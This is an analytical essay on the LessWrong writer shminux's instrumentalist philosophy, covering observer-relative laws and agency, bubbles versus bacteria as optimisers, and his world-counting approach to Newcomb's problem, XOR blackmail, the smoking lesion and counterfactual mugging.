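# shminux on AI risk and agency

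## Who shminux is and what he means by a useful model

shminux is the pseudonym of a long-standing writer on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The forum also shows the account as Shmi. He was publishing full posts there by 2014 and has kept writing into the period of large language models, the text-generating systems behind current chatbots. Alongside the posts he writes comments under other people's work and quick takes, which are short notes on a running page of his own. Much of the defence of his ideas sits in the comment threads, where other users press him and he answers in a paragraph or two. He says little about himself. Under a 2018 post he mentioned a paper he might have written "Were I still in academia", which suggests an earlier university career but names no field.

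Many of his disagreements with the forum are about AI and depend on a few terms. An agent is a system, such as a person, a chess program or perhaps a company, that someone describes as choosing actions in pursuit of goals. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour or goals fit what people want. Corrigibility is narrower, and means a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. shminux thinks that whether something is an agent depends partly on what the observer knows, although it is natural to treat agency, alignment and corrigibility as properties that a machine has or lacks. He also denies that anyone freely chooses in the usual sense. Both opinions come from his more general view of what descriptions are for.

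That general view is a kind of instrumentalism, the philosophical position that theories are tools for predicting observations. For shminux, a model is a description that an observer builds from past observations and uses to predict later ones. If a model predicts well across a wide range of cases, he asks nothing more of it, and he prefers to call it useful where others would call it true. When he says a theory is not wrong, he means only that it predicts accurately, so he considers Newton's mechanics less accurate than its successor but not wrong. Likewise, he takes "electrons exist" to mean that one can usefully model the world as containing electrons. Writing as Shmi, he calls existence a spectrum with several dimensions rather than a yes-or-no matter, and he gives numbers, fairies and historical figures places on it.

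LessWrong's favourite metaphor treats beliefs as a map and reality as the territory, and the aim of thinking is to make the map match. Yudkowsky argues that because his expectations sometimes fail, he needs one name for whatever produces his expectations and another for whatever produces the results. shminux declines to postulate a territory because he thinks it adds no prediction. His slogan is "models all the way down", after the old joke about the turtles that hold up the world. If someone asks him why a model works, he offers a deeper model, and a deeper one again if they repeat the question. He admits that the position remains highly controversial on the forum.

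He had worked out a version of it for mathematics in 2014. The physicist Eugene Wigner called the effectiveness of mathematics "unreasonable", because the mathematical structure of a theory often leads to predictions that nobody had anticipated. shminux explained this effectiveness in terms of lossy compression, the method that makes a JPEG file much smaller than the original picture at the loss of some detail. He argued that Newton's laws compress the motion of thrown rocks and orbiting planets in the same way, so that a small part of the universe, inside somebody's head, holds a shrunken and slightly inaccurate model of a much larger part. He compared a migrating bird with a ship's captain who follows it using charts and tables. Both may steer by the sun, the stars and the magnetic field, but only the captain would claim to be doing mathematics. shminux attributes this difference to their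 kinds of cognition and sees no need for mathematical objects in a realm of their own. He also noted that, taken further, the comparison implies that an amoeba solves the diffusion equation whenever it moves towards sugar.

On this account, a universe that did not "run on maths" would be one where no part could model a larger part, even coarsely, and nothing could live there. He answered the objection that one and one make two in any universe by saying that numbers are models that evolved in the minds of creatures in this one. Numbers would be useless where size has no definite meaning, much as the human idea of honour would be useless to spiders.

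The weak spot is prediction, because a JPEG stores a picture that somebody has already taken, whereas physics predicts pictures that nobody has taken yet. shminux wrote that a good approximation is "for some reason" sometimes a good extrapolation too, which leaves the reason unexplained. One commenter's explanation was that compression helps with new data when the structure it exploits is really there and fails when the structure is an artefact of the search, but shminux wants to do without phrases like "really there".

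### Laws inside the observer

In June 2018 he wrote directly about physical law in a post titled *Physics has laws, the Universe might not*. A dispute between a physics blog and a *Quanta Magazine* article claiming that there are no laws of physics prompted the post, which he labelled very raw.

He begins by defining a law that governs the universe as one that lets someone who knows it predict, with some accuracy, a later observed state of the universe from an earlier one. He specifies "observed" because people compare predictions only with other observations.

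He also argues the converse, that predictability implies laws. An observer who can predict something must have a model of it, though the model can be crude. His example is a caveman who knows that a rock falls when he lets go of it. A more careful observer knows that objects accelerate downwards at 9.81 metres per second squared, and a more abstract one knows that matter and energy curve spacetime. Any of these models counts as a law once the observer can use it again in similar but slightly different circumstances. Since the implication runs both ways, having laws is the same as being predictable.

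The title follows from this. Physics has laws because it is a collection of reusable models made by humans. The universe is somewhat predictable to the creatures inside it, but shminux leaves open whether it also has laws of its own.

Much of this is true by definition, as he half concedes when he says that the equivalence holds "at least in this framework". A commenter identified a problem with the definition. If predictability means that the predictions people actually made came out right, a lucky run of guesses would count as a law. It could instead mean that predictions would have come out right if anybody had made them. That is closer to what people want from a law, but claims about what would have happened are themselves usually supported by appealing to laws. shminux's emphasis on reuse in new circumstances seems to need the second reading.

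Philosophers have long had a version of this dispute. *Laws of Physics*, a volume from Cambridge University Press, describes a "Great Divide" between Humeans, who hold that laws merely describe how matter is distributed in the universe, and non-Humeans, who hold that laws govern it. A LessWrong post by another writer, *Natural Laws Are Descriptions, not Rules*, takes the Humean side and traces the idea that laws govern back to Descartes and Newton. shminux is plainly closer to the Humeans, but he goes further than they need to. A Humean can say that the planets followed Kepler's ellipses, and that this was a law, before anyone was around to notice. shminux thinks a law is part of an observer, so the universe had no laws before there were observers.

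### Sorting random numbers

He thinks a model should predict something, so he asked what this one predicts. He reasoned that if the universe needs no built-in laws, one might generate a toy universe without any and see whether something like a law appears to an observer in it. He tried this within days, in his 19 June 2018 post *Order from Randomness*.

The toy universe was a list of 1,024 random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. At first he treated a number's position in the list as time. He then computed the power spectrum, which measures how strong a signal's fluctuations are at each frequency, from slow to fast. Averaged over about 10,000 runs, the spectrum was flat, as it is for a signal whose values are unrelated to one another.

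Next he changed what counted as time. Physicists often tie the direction of time to the growth of entropy, roughly the disorder of a system. A list of numbers has no entropy in the ordinary sense, so he used the size of each number instead and assigned later times to larger numbers, which meant sorting the list. He could now predict that the toy universe's only quantity would always increase, but he called this prediction almost tautological. The sorted numbers lie close to a straight line, but not exactly on it. He subtracted the line and took the spectrum of what remained, this time over 100,000 samples. The power fell off with frequency f as about 1/f^1.86, so halving the frequency multiplied the power by roughly 3.6. Using physical noise instead of the computer's generator gave much the same result. He said that he did not know what it meant and asked for help.

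A commenter recognised the pattern as Brownian motion, the path of a particle that gets random knocks. After sorting, the k-th smallest of the 1,024 numbers is k/1025 on average, but each gap between neighbours is wider or narrower than the average gap. The distance from the straight line at any point is the running total of those differences. A running total of nearly independent random steps is a random walk, whose spectrum goes as 1/f². With discrete steps, the curve flattens at the highest frequencies and a straight-line fit gives an exponent somewhat below 2, which probably explains the 1.86.

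So the fractal-looking law comes from the sorting plus standard probability. In one way this fits shminux's thesis that observers create order by how they arrange what they see. But the result also depends on the arbitrary choice to use a number's rank as the time. One objection in the comments under the post is that nothing in the toy universe distinguishes one moment from another except the number's size. If the size itself is used as time, the graph becomes a straight line with no fluctuations to analyse.

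Patterns are easy to find in random data. In *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds* (2018), Cristian Calude and Karl Svozil apply algorithmic information theory and Ramsey theory to a bare numerical model of a universe, and they report that spurious laws turn up almost everywhere. Ramsey theory studies the order that must appear in any large enough structure. For instance, whatever number you choose, a long enough string of zeros and ones contains that many equally spaced copies of the same digit. We therefore learn very little from finding a pattern in noise. The laws of physics are different because they keep working on data nobody had when they were framed, which is the reuse shminux demands of a law.

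The experiment also falls short of the thesis because no part of the sequence represents an observer. On shminux's definition a law exists in an observer, and in the June post he had asked how part of the sequence might represent one. In the experiment he sorted the numbers himself, from outside, with all 1,024 in front of him, while a creature living among them would have had to sort them from within. He showed that an outsider can impose a regular ordering on random material, but it is still open whether anything inside the sequence could come to hold a law.

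The most direct objection to the whole idea appeared under *Physics has laws, the Universe might not*. One commenter argued that a universe of random numbers is not lawless, because it has a short and orderly description, namely that every string of length n is equally likely. Anyone who discusses or simulates a toy universe has to give a description of this kind, and it serves as a law. A reply separates two questions that the objection conflates: whether a universe has laws as seen from outside, and whether anyone inside can observe them. A short program can produce a random universe in which nothing looks like a law of nature. This fits shminux's definition well, since he counts only what makes the universe appear predictable to an observer within it. But I don't think it answers the objection if the toy universe has an observer. That observer could not predict the next number, but could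 repeatedly predict with great confidence that the next thousand would average about a half. That is a reusable model, and it works because of the rule that generated the numbers.

When someone suggested that an infinite random sequence would contain every finite universe, including ours, shminux agreed that this sort of musing had not yet advanced science. He pointed out that his own sequences were finite.

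### Is "only in the mind" a claim about the world?

The claim that laws or numbers exist only in minds is a claim about what the world contains. Although shminux professes to have no use for such claims, he makes them. In one quick take he called it rather obvious that there are no "Platonic" laws of physics, meaning laws that exist apart from matter and minds. He wrote that the world just is, and everything else is emergent. A critic replied that he seemed sure of several negative metaphysical claims at once. Nobody in the discussion names an observation that would differ if Platonic laws did exist, so by his own rule denying them is as idle as asserting them.

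Writing as Shmi, he answers that he would dispute that "real" is a useful category at this depth, but can provisionally accept something like a universe that exists. He calls it critical that people have no direct access to the underlying reality. They are tiny parts of the world, and they are stuck with models whichever side is right. In the 2018 post, he likewise allowed that physical laws might well be objective features of the universe, and he described his own account as one more model.

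This supports the modest position that nobody should claim to know what lies beneath the models, but not the bolder one in the quick take, because a lack of access to Platonic laws is no evidence that there are none.

Even someone who holds the modest position has to explain why models work at all. In a long exchange, one commenter pointed out that most possible sequences of observations have no structure, while ours have a great deal. A student who scores 95% on a test has probably not guessed every answer, and by the same reasoning the success of physics suggests that there is something for physics to be right about. shminux replied that an observer cannot exist without some predictability, since even breathing requires a body that can count on air, so anyone able to ask the question will find regularities. The commenter answered that this explains far too little, since it leaves open why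 the laws of physics don't change every Sunday.

I think the commenter has the stronger argument. shminux also replied that steady progress need not have an end point, since models might improve forever, or stall because each gain in accuracy takes exponentially more computation. That is a fair answer to the commenter's expectation of a final theory, but it doesn't address the success of present theories.

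shminux says that giving up the idea of a territory keeps people from wasting effort on whether numbers or other universes exist, or on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, until someone proposes an observation that would bear on the question. He thinks that assuming an external reality is sometimes useful and sometimes gets in the way. A sympathetic reader took him to mean that something outside our minds produces the regularity, but that settling whether quarks are "out there" would not improve anyone's predictions. The reader disagreed with the second claim, because settling the question might improve predictions later. The history of atoms gives this objection some support. Ernst Mach and other physicists of the late nineteenth century regarded atoms as a convenient fiction, while Einstein took them literally enough in 1905 to calculate how far their collisions should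 push a visible grain suspended in water, and Jean Perrin's measurements confirmed his result. shminux could reply that the atomic model proved useful, which is true, but people who thought atoms were a fiction had less reason to look for evidence of them.

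## Whether agency is in the system or in the observer

If a law of physics belongs to an observer's model, an agent may too, shminux argued in an earlier post, *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*. He takes agency to mean the capacity to act and make choices, and he guesses that people often see it only because they cannot explain or predict what the supposed agent does.

When a program misbehaves, shminux observes, its user may feel that a hostile mind is at work and swear at it, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug. The program is the same, so the difference must lie in what they know. The impression of a mind also fades as the observer learns more. Computer-controlled characters in a game may seem clever at first but stupid once the player can anticipate them. A nurse told shminux that hospital staff learn to treat difficult patients similarly, as something like an algorithm that needs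 debugging. In his view, a being that could foresee every human choice would regard people as automatons. He thinks he would credit himself with much less agency if he could inspect his own thoughts completely, probably "because it would cease to be a useful concept."

shminux argues that someone who expects random behaviour has still made a prediction, so dice are not a counterexample, even though nobody can predict the next throw and hardly anyone thinks a die has a will. He has in mind Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which a person cannot make a useful prediction, even a statistical one.

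A commenter gave an example from the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Brawl*. The commenter had learned to beat every friend with a routine of getting behind a shielding opponent, waiting for the roll and punishing it, which felt like playing against the computer. But in two games against the best player in the state, the commenter landed only one light hit. When the two later practised together, they watched a replay, and the stronger player pointed out that the commenter responded to certain situations the same way every time. "You play like a robot, in a bad way," the stronger player said. The commenter's friends had presumably seen a formidable opponent.

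Another commenter pointed out that these players were predictably *wrong*. If they had predictably found the right move, the expert would have admired their judgement instead of calling them robots. This commenter had also written a simulated robot that hunts for virtual food, and granted it limited agency despite knowing exactly how it worked. A third reader complained that the post conflates agency, intelligence and personhood. A predictable player may seem unintelligent but still acts and makes choices, which is all that shminux's definition requires.

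These objections are fair, because his examples concern how much agency things *seem* to have. He needs another premise to draw conclusions about what agency is, and in the comments he supplied one, that agency is relative to the observer and no absolute difference separates true from apparent agency. That follows if it is "models all the way down", but someone who rejects that slogan can accept all his examples and conclude that people sometimes see agency where there is none. One commenter did so, and suggested that evolution made us quick to see agency in anything dangerous because overlooking a real enemy is worse than imagining one.

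When asked whether he meant the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals, shminux said the idea was similar. But he thought it was less a stance than an involuntary reaction people have when they fail to predict a system. This differs substantially from Dennett's view, since Dennett recommends the stance because it predicts well. By shminux's own standard, the reaction would then be a poor model, because getting angry at a printer does not help anyone predict the next paper jam.

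shminux says that if you keep running from a tornado and keep finding yourself in its path, it will seem to have a mind of its own. A commenter replied that a tornado would not do this by chance, so if it followed you everywhere, that would be evidence of purpose. shminux suggested that your movements might be disturbing the air and drawing the tornado after you without your knowing. If so, you would not be in a state of Knightian uncertainty, because you could predict that the tornado would end up where you were, even if you could not predict its next turn. Calling something an agent is most helpful when the observer can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there.

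### Bubbles and bacteria

Years later, in a discussion of a research plan for AI alignment, someone asked whether an *E. coli* bacterium is an agent, and whether it has a model of the world or a utility function, meaning a numerical ranking of outcomes. shminux was puzzled that researchers spent so little time on such basics. He also linked to an older post of his, which conjectured that the questions might have no answer. He had suggested that vapour bubbles "maximizing their volume" in a pot of boiling water do not differ in kind from bacteria following a sugar gradient. He often returns to the comparison. Both bob about in all directions, growing and dividing, while the bacterium inches towards more sugar and the bubble inches upwards. He asks what internal difference would make only one of them an optimiser.

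shminux wants to settle whether agency is in the system or in the observer before anyone talks about the goals of AI. People who worry about advanced AI often say that it will pursue a goal nobody intended. But if we cannot say why a bacterium pursues sugar while a bubble does not pursue height, then "this system has a goal" may mean only that the speaker cannot follow how the system works. shminux therefore proposed starting with something everybody understands, and asked what research into the "real" agency of a thermometer would look like. Another commenter added that one can fit a utility function to any sequence of actions, so saying only that a system maximises one does not predict anything.

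A commenter on shminux's 2018 post about choice, *Decisions are not about changing the world*, wrote that agency is control systems, which experiments can detect in living organisms and some machines and can show to be absent from other things. Such experiments might distinguish the bubble from the bacterium. A control system senses some quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. To find one, an experimenter disturbs the quantity and watches for a response that opposes the disturbance, then interferes with the sensor to see whether the response goes wrong. A thermostat, for example, turns up the heating if you open a window in winter, but lets the room go cold if you wrap its sensor in a warm cloth.

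If you push the bubble down with a spoon and let go, it rises again because the water around it is denser. A commenter under the earlier post compared this kind of return to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre using energy from the push. A dog that follows its master, by contrast, spends its own energy. This energy criterion is not quite enough by itself, since a growing bubble draws heat from the water and so from the stove. The bubble's volume is a better test. Below a certain radius, as Gizmodo explains, the pressure from surface tension exceeds the pressure of the vapour. A bubble squeezed below that size collapses, while a larger one keeps growing, so it does not return to any particular volume.

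The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. Its receptors and the chemistry behind them compare the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. If you turn it away from the sugar, it tumbles more often until a run happens to take it up the gradient again. If you disable the receptor, it still swims but no longer gathers where the sugar is. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that the bacteria also collect around chemicals they can sense but cannot use as food, so an experimenter can fool a bacterium with a false signal. A bubble can't be fooled this way because it has no sensor and rises only because the surrounding water pushes it up.

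So there is an internal difference, and it becomes clearer as one learns more about the bacterium. One of shminux's correspondents gave him much the same answer, saying that the bacterium's chemical states amount to a very small model of its surroundings and that this model affects what it does next. Plus Magazine similarly describes agency in biology as the ability to read and respond to signals.

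The comparison with bubbles is more persuasive if you look only at behaviour. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system roughly as one that moves from a wide range of states into a small set of them, even when disturbed along the way. Bubbles that start all over the bottom of a pot end up at the surface even if you nudge them, so they seem to fit this definition.

shminux did not regard the control-system reply as an objection. He agreed that multi-level control systems are a good way to model much behaviour that looks like agency, and thought biologists and neuroscientists should use them more. But he said that the approach describes some behaviour without telling us what an agent *is*. He has a point, because a thermostat passes the test and so does the float valve in a toilet cistern, and many people would not call either an agent. One can choose how to use the word. But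 the difference between the bacterium and the bubble does not depend on that choice, or on how little the observer knows.

### Understanding a chess program

In the 2018 thread, shminux granted that high-level structures look "awfully like agents", but said that the intentional stance tends to dissipate as we understand them better. A commenter asked whether this still holds when the agent has more computing power than we do, and gave the example of a chess program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations of the game and spends more effort on those that have turned out well so far. Someone could know every line of the code and still be unable to name the next move, because the calculation is too long to do by hand. But they could predict that the move would be good and that they would probably lose. The commenter therefore models the program mainly as something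 that selects good chess moves.

The example separates understanding how a system works from being able to predict it, which shminux tends to conflate. He could still maintain that agency depends on the observer, because an observer with unlimited computing power could predict every move without mentioning the goal of winning. But this abandons much of the original post, since a person who knows the code and talks about winning is not confused, but is using the goal as the best available way to predict the system.

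In a 1981 essay, Dennett argued that even the unlimited observer could miss something real. He imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour from physics alone, and said they would miss something if they failed to see how many different physical routes would have led to the same outcome. Likewise, the chess program would have beaten a weak opponent who chose other defences, but a list of the moves actually played does not show this.

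### Causes at two levels

shminux's deeper objection to agents comes from physics. He says that physics has no "top-down causation", by which he means that a choice cannot reach down and alter what the particles do. The control-system commenter thought that such an argument would also abolish cars, jumbo jets and atoms. shminux replied that it is very useful to model a car as a car, and that using concepts that work is the whole point of his posts.

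Another commenter proposed a way for high-level causes to be real without interfering with the physics. (This was probably the user jessicata, since Shmi, in *All of Shmi's Comments + Replies*, recalls discussing macrostates and microstates with her or him under that name.) Let s be the complete low-level state of a system, and let t_low(s) be the state that physics produces next. A function f turns each low-level state into a coarser, high-level description. The high-level rule, t_high, takes a description and returns the set of descriptions that might come next, because a coarse description often leaves the outcome open. The two levels are compatible if, for every s,

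f(t_low(s)) ∈ t_high(f(s)).

If you let the physics run for one step and then describe the result, the high-level rule must allow that description.

In a simple example, a room has a thermostat set to 20 degrees, and its temperature moves one degree towards 20 every minute until it gets there. The low-level state is the exact temperature. The high-level description is "cold" below 20, "right" at 20 and "warm" above it. The high-level rule is that a cold room will be either cold or right a minute later. A room at 17 degrees moves to 18, which is still cold, and a room at 19 moves to 20, which is right, so the rule holds in both cases. A rule that a cold room is always right a minute later would fail at 17. The first rule is compatible with the physics, so one can say that the room warmed up because it was cold, without assuming that the coldness itself pushed any molecules.

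shminux accepted nearly all of this. "Absolutely," he wrote, "once you replace 'true' with 'useful'". He recognised the condition as what physicists call an effective theory, one that works at its own scale without tracking the details underneath, as thermodynamics does for the motion of molecules. He even allowed that in such a theory an agent's decision can be a cause of change in the world, and called this a flavour of compatibilism, the view that choice is compatible with physical law. He drew the line at free choice in a stronger sense, which would let several high-level outcomes follow from one and the same low-level state. In the example, a cold room may stay cold or become right, but a room at exactly 17 degrees can only stay cold. The commenter agreed with him about that too, so little remained between them except whether to call the high-level states real or useful.

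But compatibility with physics is an easy condition to satisfy. A high-level rule that allows every outcome always meets it, though it predicts nothing, and one could also write a compatible rule in which the bubble "seeks" the surface. So compatibility shows that a system may be described as an agent, but one still needs something like the disturbance test to tell whether that description picks out anything special.

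### Agents as a cluster

Biologists have a similar dispute. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes organisms that are real agents from those that merely act as if they were. James DiFrisco, another philosopher of biology, regards talk of an organism's decisions as convenient shorthand for the mechanism that determines its behaviour. His view is close to shminux's, though DiFrisco exempts creatures that can report their own mental states. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that agency in her sense involves no conscious desire or intention, and that its presence in all living things is a testable hypothesis.

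*We are confused about agency*, a more recent LessWrong post, questions whether anyone needs to settle the matter. It takes its title from a saying common among researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who often use it to argue for delaying AI until the mathematics is ready. The post's author is about 65% confident that the saying is wrong and suggests that agency may be more like life, which takes many forms through many mechanisms and which biologists study without a sharp definition. In the comments, the author calls agents an "empirical cluster" of systems that share properties such as learning and planning to steer towards narrow targets. Asked about a list of awkward cases, the author accepted a nematode worm, an ant swarm and the company Amazon as agents, rejected evolution by natural selection, and called a thermostat a very weak agent or none at all. The author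 thought the agent frame was sometimes useful for the United Kingdom and sometimes not.

shminux might have given that last answer himself. But he wants the simple cases settled before people discuss the goals of AI, and the author would rather ask which dangerous properties a particular system has. When a critic objected that AI safety cannot afford to give up formal rigour, the author replied that only some safety plans depend on a precise definition of agency. The history of biology supports the author here, since geneticists learned a great deal without first agreeing on what counts as alive.

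One commenter argued, much as shminux does, that the separation between an agent and its surroundings is in the map, not the territory. Another replied that when a chair stands on a floor, the molecular bonds within each are far stronger than any between them, and any sufficiently detailed description has to include that difference, whoever writes it. The commenter added that the same is true of people, because far more information flows within a brain than between two people exchanging comments.

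Someone else asked whether one could rule out on theoretical grounds that physics itself is an agent. The equations of motion for a thrown stone can be written as a rule that the stone takes the path with the least "action", a quantity computed from its energies along the way. This raises the same problem as the bubble, and the same test helps. If you knock the stone off course, it follows the least-action path from its new position instead of heading for its old landing place.

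shminux's own judgement of language models fits this test better than it fits his theory. Nobody can trace in detail how a large model arrives at its text, so by the argument of *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* such models ought to seem full of agency. Yet Shmi, in *Do you notice the sound your brain makes*, agreed with the description "general world understanding but not agency" and wondered whether "General Tool" might be a better name. Another forum user has given a reason for treating raw language models as weak optimisers: if you change the opening prompt, the model ends up doing something quite different, whereas the Go program AlphaGo plays to win whatever its opponent does. The author of *We are confused about agency*, on the other hand, counts the language model Claude as an agent, with or without a surrounding program that lets it act. One could investigate that disagreement by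 giving such a system a task, blocking its usual route and seeing whether it finds another.

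## Decisions as learning which world one is in

If people are agents only in somebody's model of them, it is unclear what happens when they choose. shminux answered this in July 2018 in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, where he argues that people who decide are finding out which world is theirs. He denies that anyone has metaphysical free will, by which he means a magical ability to change the world just by deciding to. As far as we know from physics, he writes, people are automatons, perhaps with some randomness, who think of themselves as agents. He compares a person to a passenger in an invisible car who watches the landscape go by and keeps correcting a map of what lies ahead. The passenger often guesses well and experiences the guesses as choices.

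He admits that this is uncomfortable, since it leaves people spinning a fake steering wheel. To anyone who asks why they should then bother to decide, he answers that they can't help it. He quotes a joke by Ambrose Bierce in which a philosopher protests that hanging is unjust because there is no free will. The officer agrees that there is none and says he hangs people because he must.

shminux thinks quantum randomness doesn't make free choice possible, because the choice would then come from physics rather than from the person. One commenter replied that a random event need not have happened, so other outcomes were really possible. shminux answered that "need" is a human concept with no counterpart in physics, and the two soon gave up on the discussion.

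The car comparison goes further than the physics supports. If physics is deterministic, only one future can follow from the exact present, but the deciding may still be part of what produces that future. A commenter under *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, a LessWrong post of July 2025, illustrated this with two calculations. F is a long calculation whose answer nobody knows yet, and G is F plus ten. If F comes to 5, then G is 15, and neither could have come out differently, but G still depends on F in a sense. Someone's deliberation may be like F and its result like G. shminux came close to granting this when he allowed that a decision can be a cause in a high-level theory. He still denies that a person in exactly the same physical state could have done something else, but people who talk about deciding in the everyday sense need not claim that. Another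 commenter pointed out that we also ask what a driverless car "decided" before it crashed.

### Counting worlds

Most of the post is a response to *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Decision theorists disagree about how to evaluate an act. Causal decision theorists judge it only by what it would cause, holding everything else fixed, while evidential decision theorists judge it by how good the news would be if you learned that you had done it. Yudkowsky and Soares propose choosing as if you were determining the output of your own reasoning procedure wherever it runs, including in a twin or in the mind of someone predicting you.

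shminux thinks that all three theories get bogged down in reasoning about their own reasoning. He would list the worlds a person might be in, with a probability and a payoff for each, and compare the average for people who do one thing with the average for people who do another.

Suppose twins know they reason in the same way, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The paper adds that the twins decide in separate rooms without communicating, which shminux dismisses as "meaningless verbal fluff". In his view, a world where the twins choose differently is as impossible as one where 1 = 2. He therefore counts only two worlds, and the twins get more money in the one where both cooperate than in the one where both defect.

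Not everyone accepts that this makes cooperating rational. The blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a version with prison sentences in which rational twins both confess and serve five years, while irrational twins stay silent and serve one. On this view, confessing is rational because it shortens a twin's own sentence whatever the other does, and a person can be worse off for being rational.

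Newcomb's problem divides people in the same way. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* describes the standard version, in which one box visibly holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor with a nearly perfect record has put the million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Two-boxers argue that the contents are already fixed, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more.

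If the predictor is perfect, shminux replies, there are only two worlds. One contains a one-boxer with $1,000,000 and the other a two-boxer with $1,000, and by choosing you find out which of these people you are. In a later quick take, he noted that a perfect predictor doesn't need the boxes. It could give $1,000 to everyone who would take both and $1,000,000 to everyone who would take one, and he jokingly declared the paradox dissolved. But a two-boxer can agree that it pays to be the kind of person who takes one box. The quick take doesn't address the disputed question, which is what to do once the boxes are in front of you.

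With a fallible predictor, there are four worlds, including a rare one where a two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of people, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

### XOR blackmail

In this puzzle, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and foresees what she would do if she got a certain letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

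shminux assumes that the predictor is perfect and writes to everyone who qualifies, and that nobody pays without a letter. If p is the chance of termites, there are four worlds:

| Kind of person | Termites? | Probability | Letter? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Yes | p | No | $1,000,000 |
| Would pay | No | 1 − p | Yes | $1,000 |
| Would not pay | Yes | p | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| Would not pay | No | 1 − p | No | $0 |

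If p is the chance of termites, a payer loses 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) on average and a non-payer loses 1,000,000p, so the non-payer is better off by 1,000(1 − p). If p is one in ten, that is $900. Paying does not affect whether there are termites and only determines who gets the letter.

shminux warns that it is easy to overlook the person who would pay but has termites and so gets no letter. Anyone who starts counting when the letter arrives leaves out that world and the one where a non-payer has no termites. In the two remaining worlds, the payer loses $1,000 and the non-payer loses $1,000,000, so paying seems better by $999,000. shminux gets the sensible answer, not paying, because he counts from before the letter arrives, and he faults Yudkowsky and Soares for asking what to do once it has come.

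### The smoking lesion

His method has more difficulty with the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. A woman who can't observe whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

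shminux listed eight worlds, one for each combination of smoking, lesion and cancer, and concluded that smoking has the higher expected payoff. Commenters noticed that his table gave nothing to people who have neither the lesion nor cancer, though they should get the million. He later agreed, but said that it made no difference. He had assumed that only people with the lesion enjoy smoking, so nobody else would consider it.

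Another commenter suggested that the table should include the chance of having the lesion. That chance can decide the answer, as a calculation that is not in shminux's post shows. Let a be the chance that a smoker has the lesion, and b the chance that a non-smoker has it. The prospect of escaping cancer is worth $10,000 to someone with the lesion and $990,000 to someone without it. The two averages are therefore

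smoking: 1,000 + 10,000a + 990,000(1 − a)

refraining: 10,000b + 990,000(1 − b)

and smoking comes out ahead by 1,000 − 980,000(a − b).

If exactly the people with the lesion smoke, a is 1 and b is 0, so smokers average $11,000 and non-smokers $990,000. If the chance of the lesion is the same whatever the woman does, a equals b and smokers average $1,000 more. Refraining becomes the better choice once a exceeds b by about a tenth of a percentage point, so smoking needs to be only slight evidence of the lesion.

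The figures of $11,000 and $990,000 are also the averages in Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor. A commenter under *The Smoking Lesion*, another post on LessWrong, argued that the two problems are precisely equivalent when the correlations match. But shminux takes one box and smokes. In Newcomb's problem, he treats the choice as revealing what is in the closed box. If deciding is learning, smoking should reveal the lesion in the same way. The usual reason for holding the chance of the lesion fixed is that smoking doesn't cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares can also treat the cases differently, because the prediction is based on how the woman reasons and the lesion is not. shminux rejects both explanations. He writes that it is irrelevant whether a common cause produces the correlation, the cancer causes the desire to smoke, or the desire causes the cancer.

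His assumption about who enjoys smoking offers a way out. If only people with the lesion enjoy it, a woman who notices the desire knows that she has the lesion. She can expect $11,000 if she smokes and $10,000 if she doesn't, so she should smoke. But a critic told him that in the usual version people without the lesion enjoy smoking too, so the desire doesn't prove that she has it. shminux answered that one could then assign the probabilities "as appropriate", which leaves open whether a and b should differ. The critic concluded that part of the problem was being solved before the counting began.

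One can count worlds and state explicitly which facts to hold fixed. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment judges an option by worlds in which the person takes it and every fact that the decision does not causally affect stays as it actually is. This keeps the lesion the same whether or not the woman smokes. It also keeps the contents of Newcomb's boxes the same whichever option the player chooses, which removes shminux's reason for leaving the $1,000 behind.

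### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

Before the toss, there are two equally likely worlds for each kind of person. Someone who would pay gains $10,000 in the heads world and loses $100 in the tails world, an average gain of $4,950, while someone who would refuse gets nothing in either. After the coin lands tails, the heads worlds are ruled out and paying costs $100.

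The commenter who proposed the two-level account of causes gave shminux a version of this problem that replaces the coin with whether the thousandth digit of pi is odd or even. Shminux found the setup unclear but called the problem trivial, because someone who refuses to pay ends up better off. That is true only if gains and losses are counted from after the digit is known. In XOR blackmail, he had counted them from before the letter came. He did the same for a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where he said that someone who would take both boxes if they saw them full will hardly ever see them full. By the same reasoning, someone who would refuse to pay Omega never gets the $10,000.

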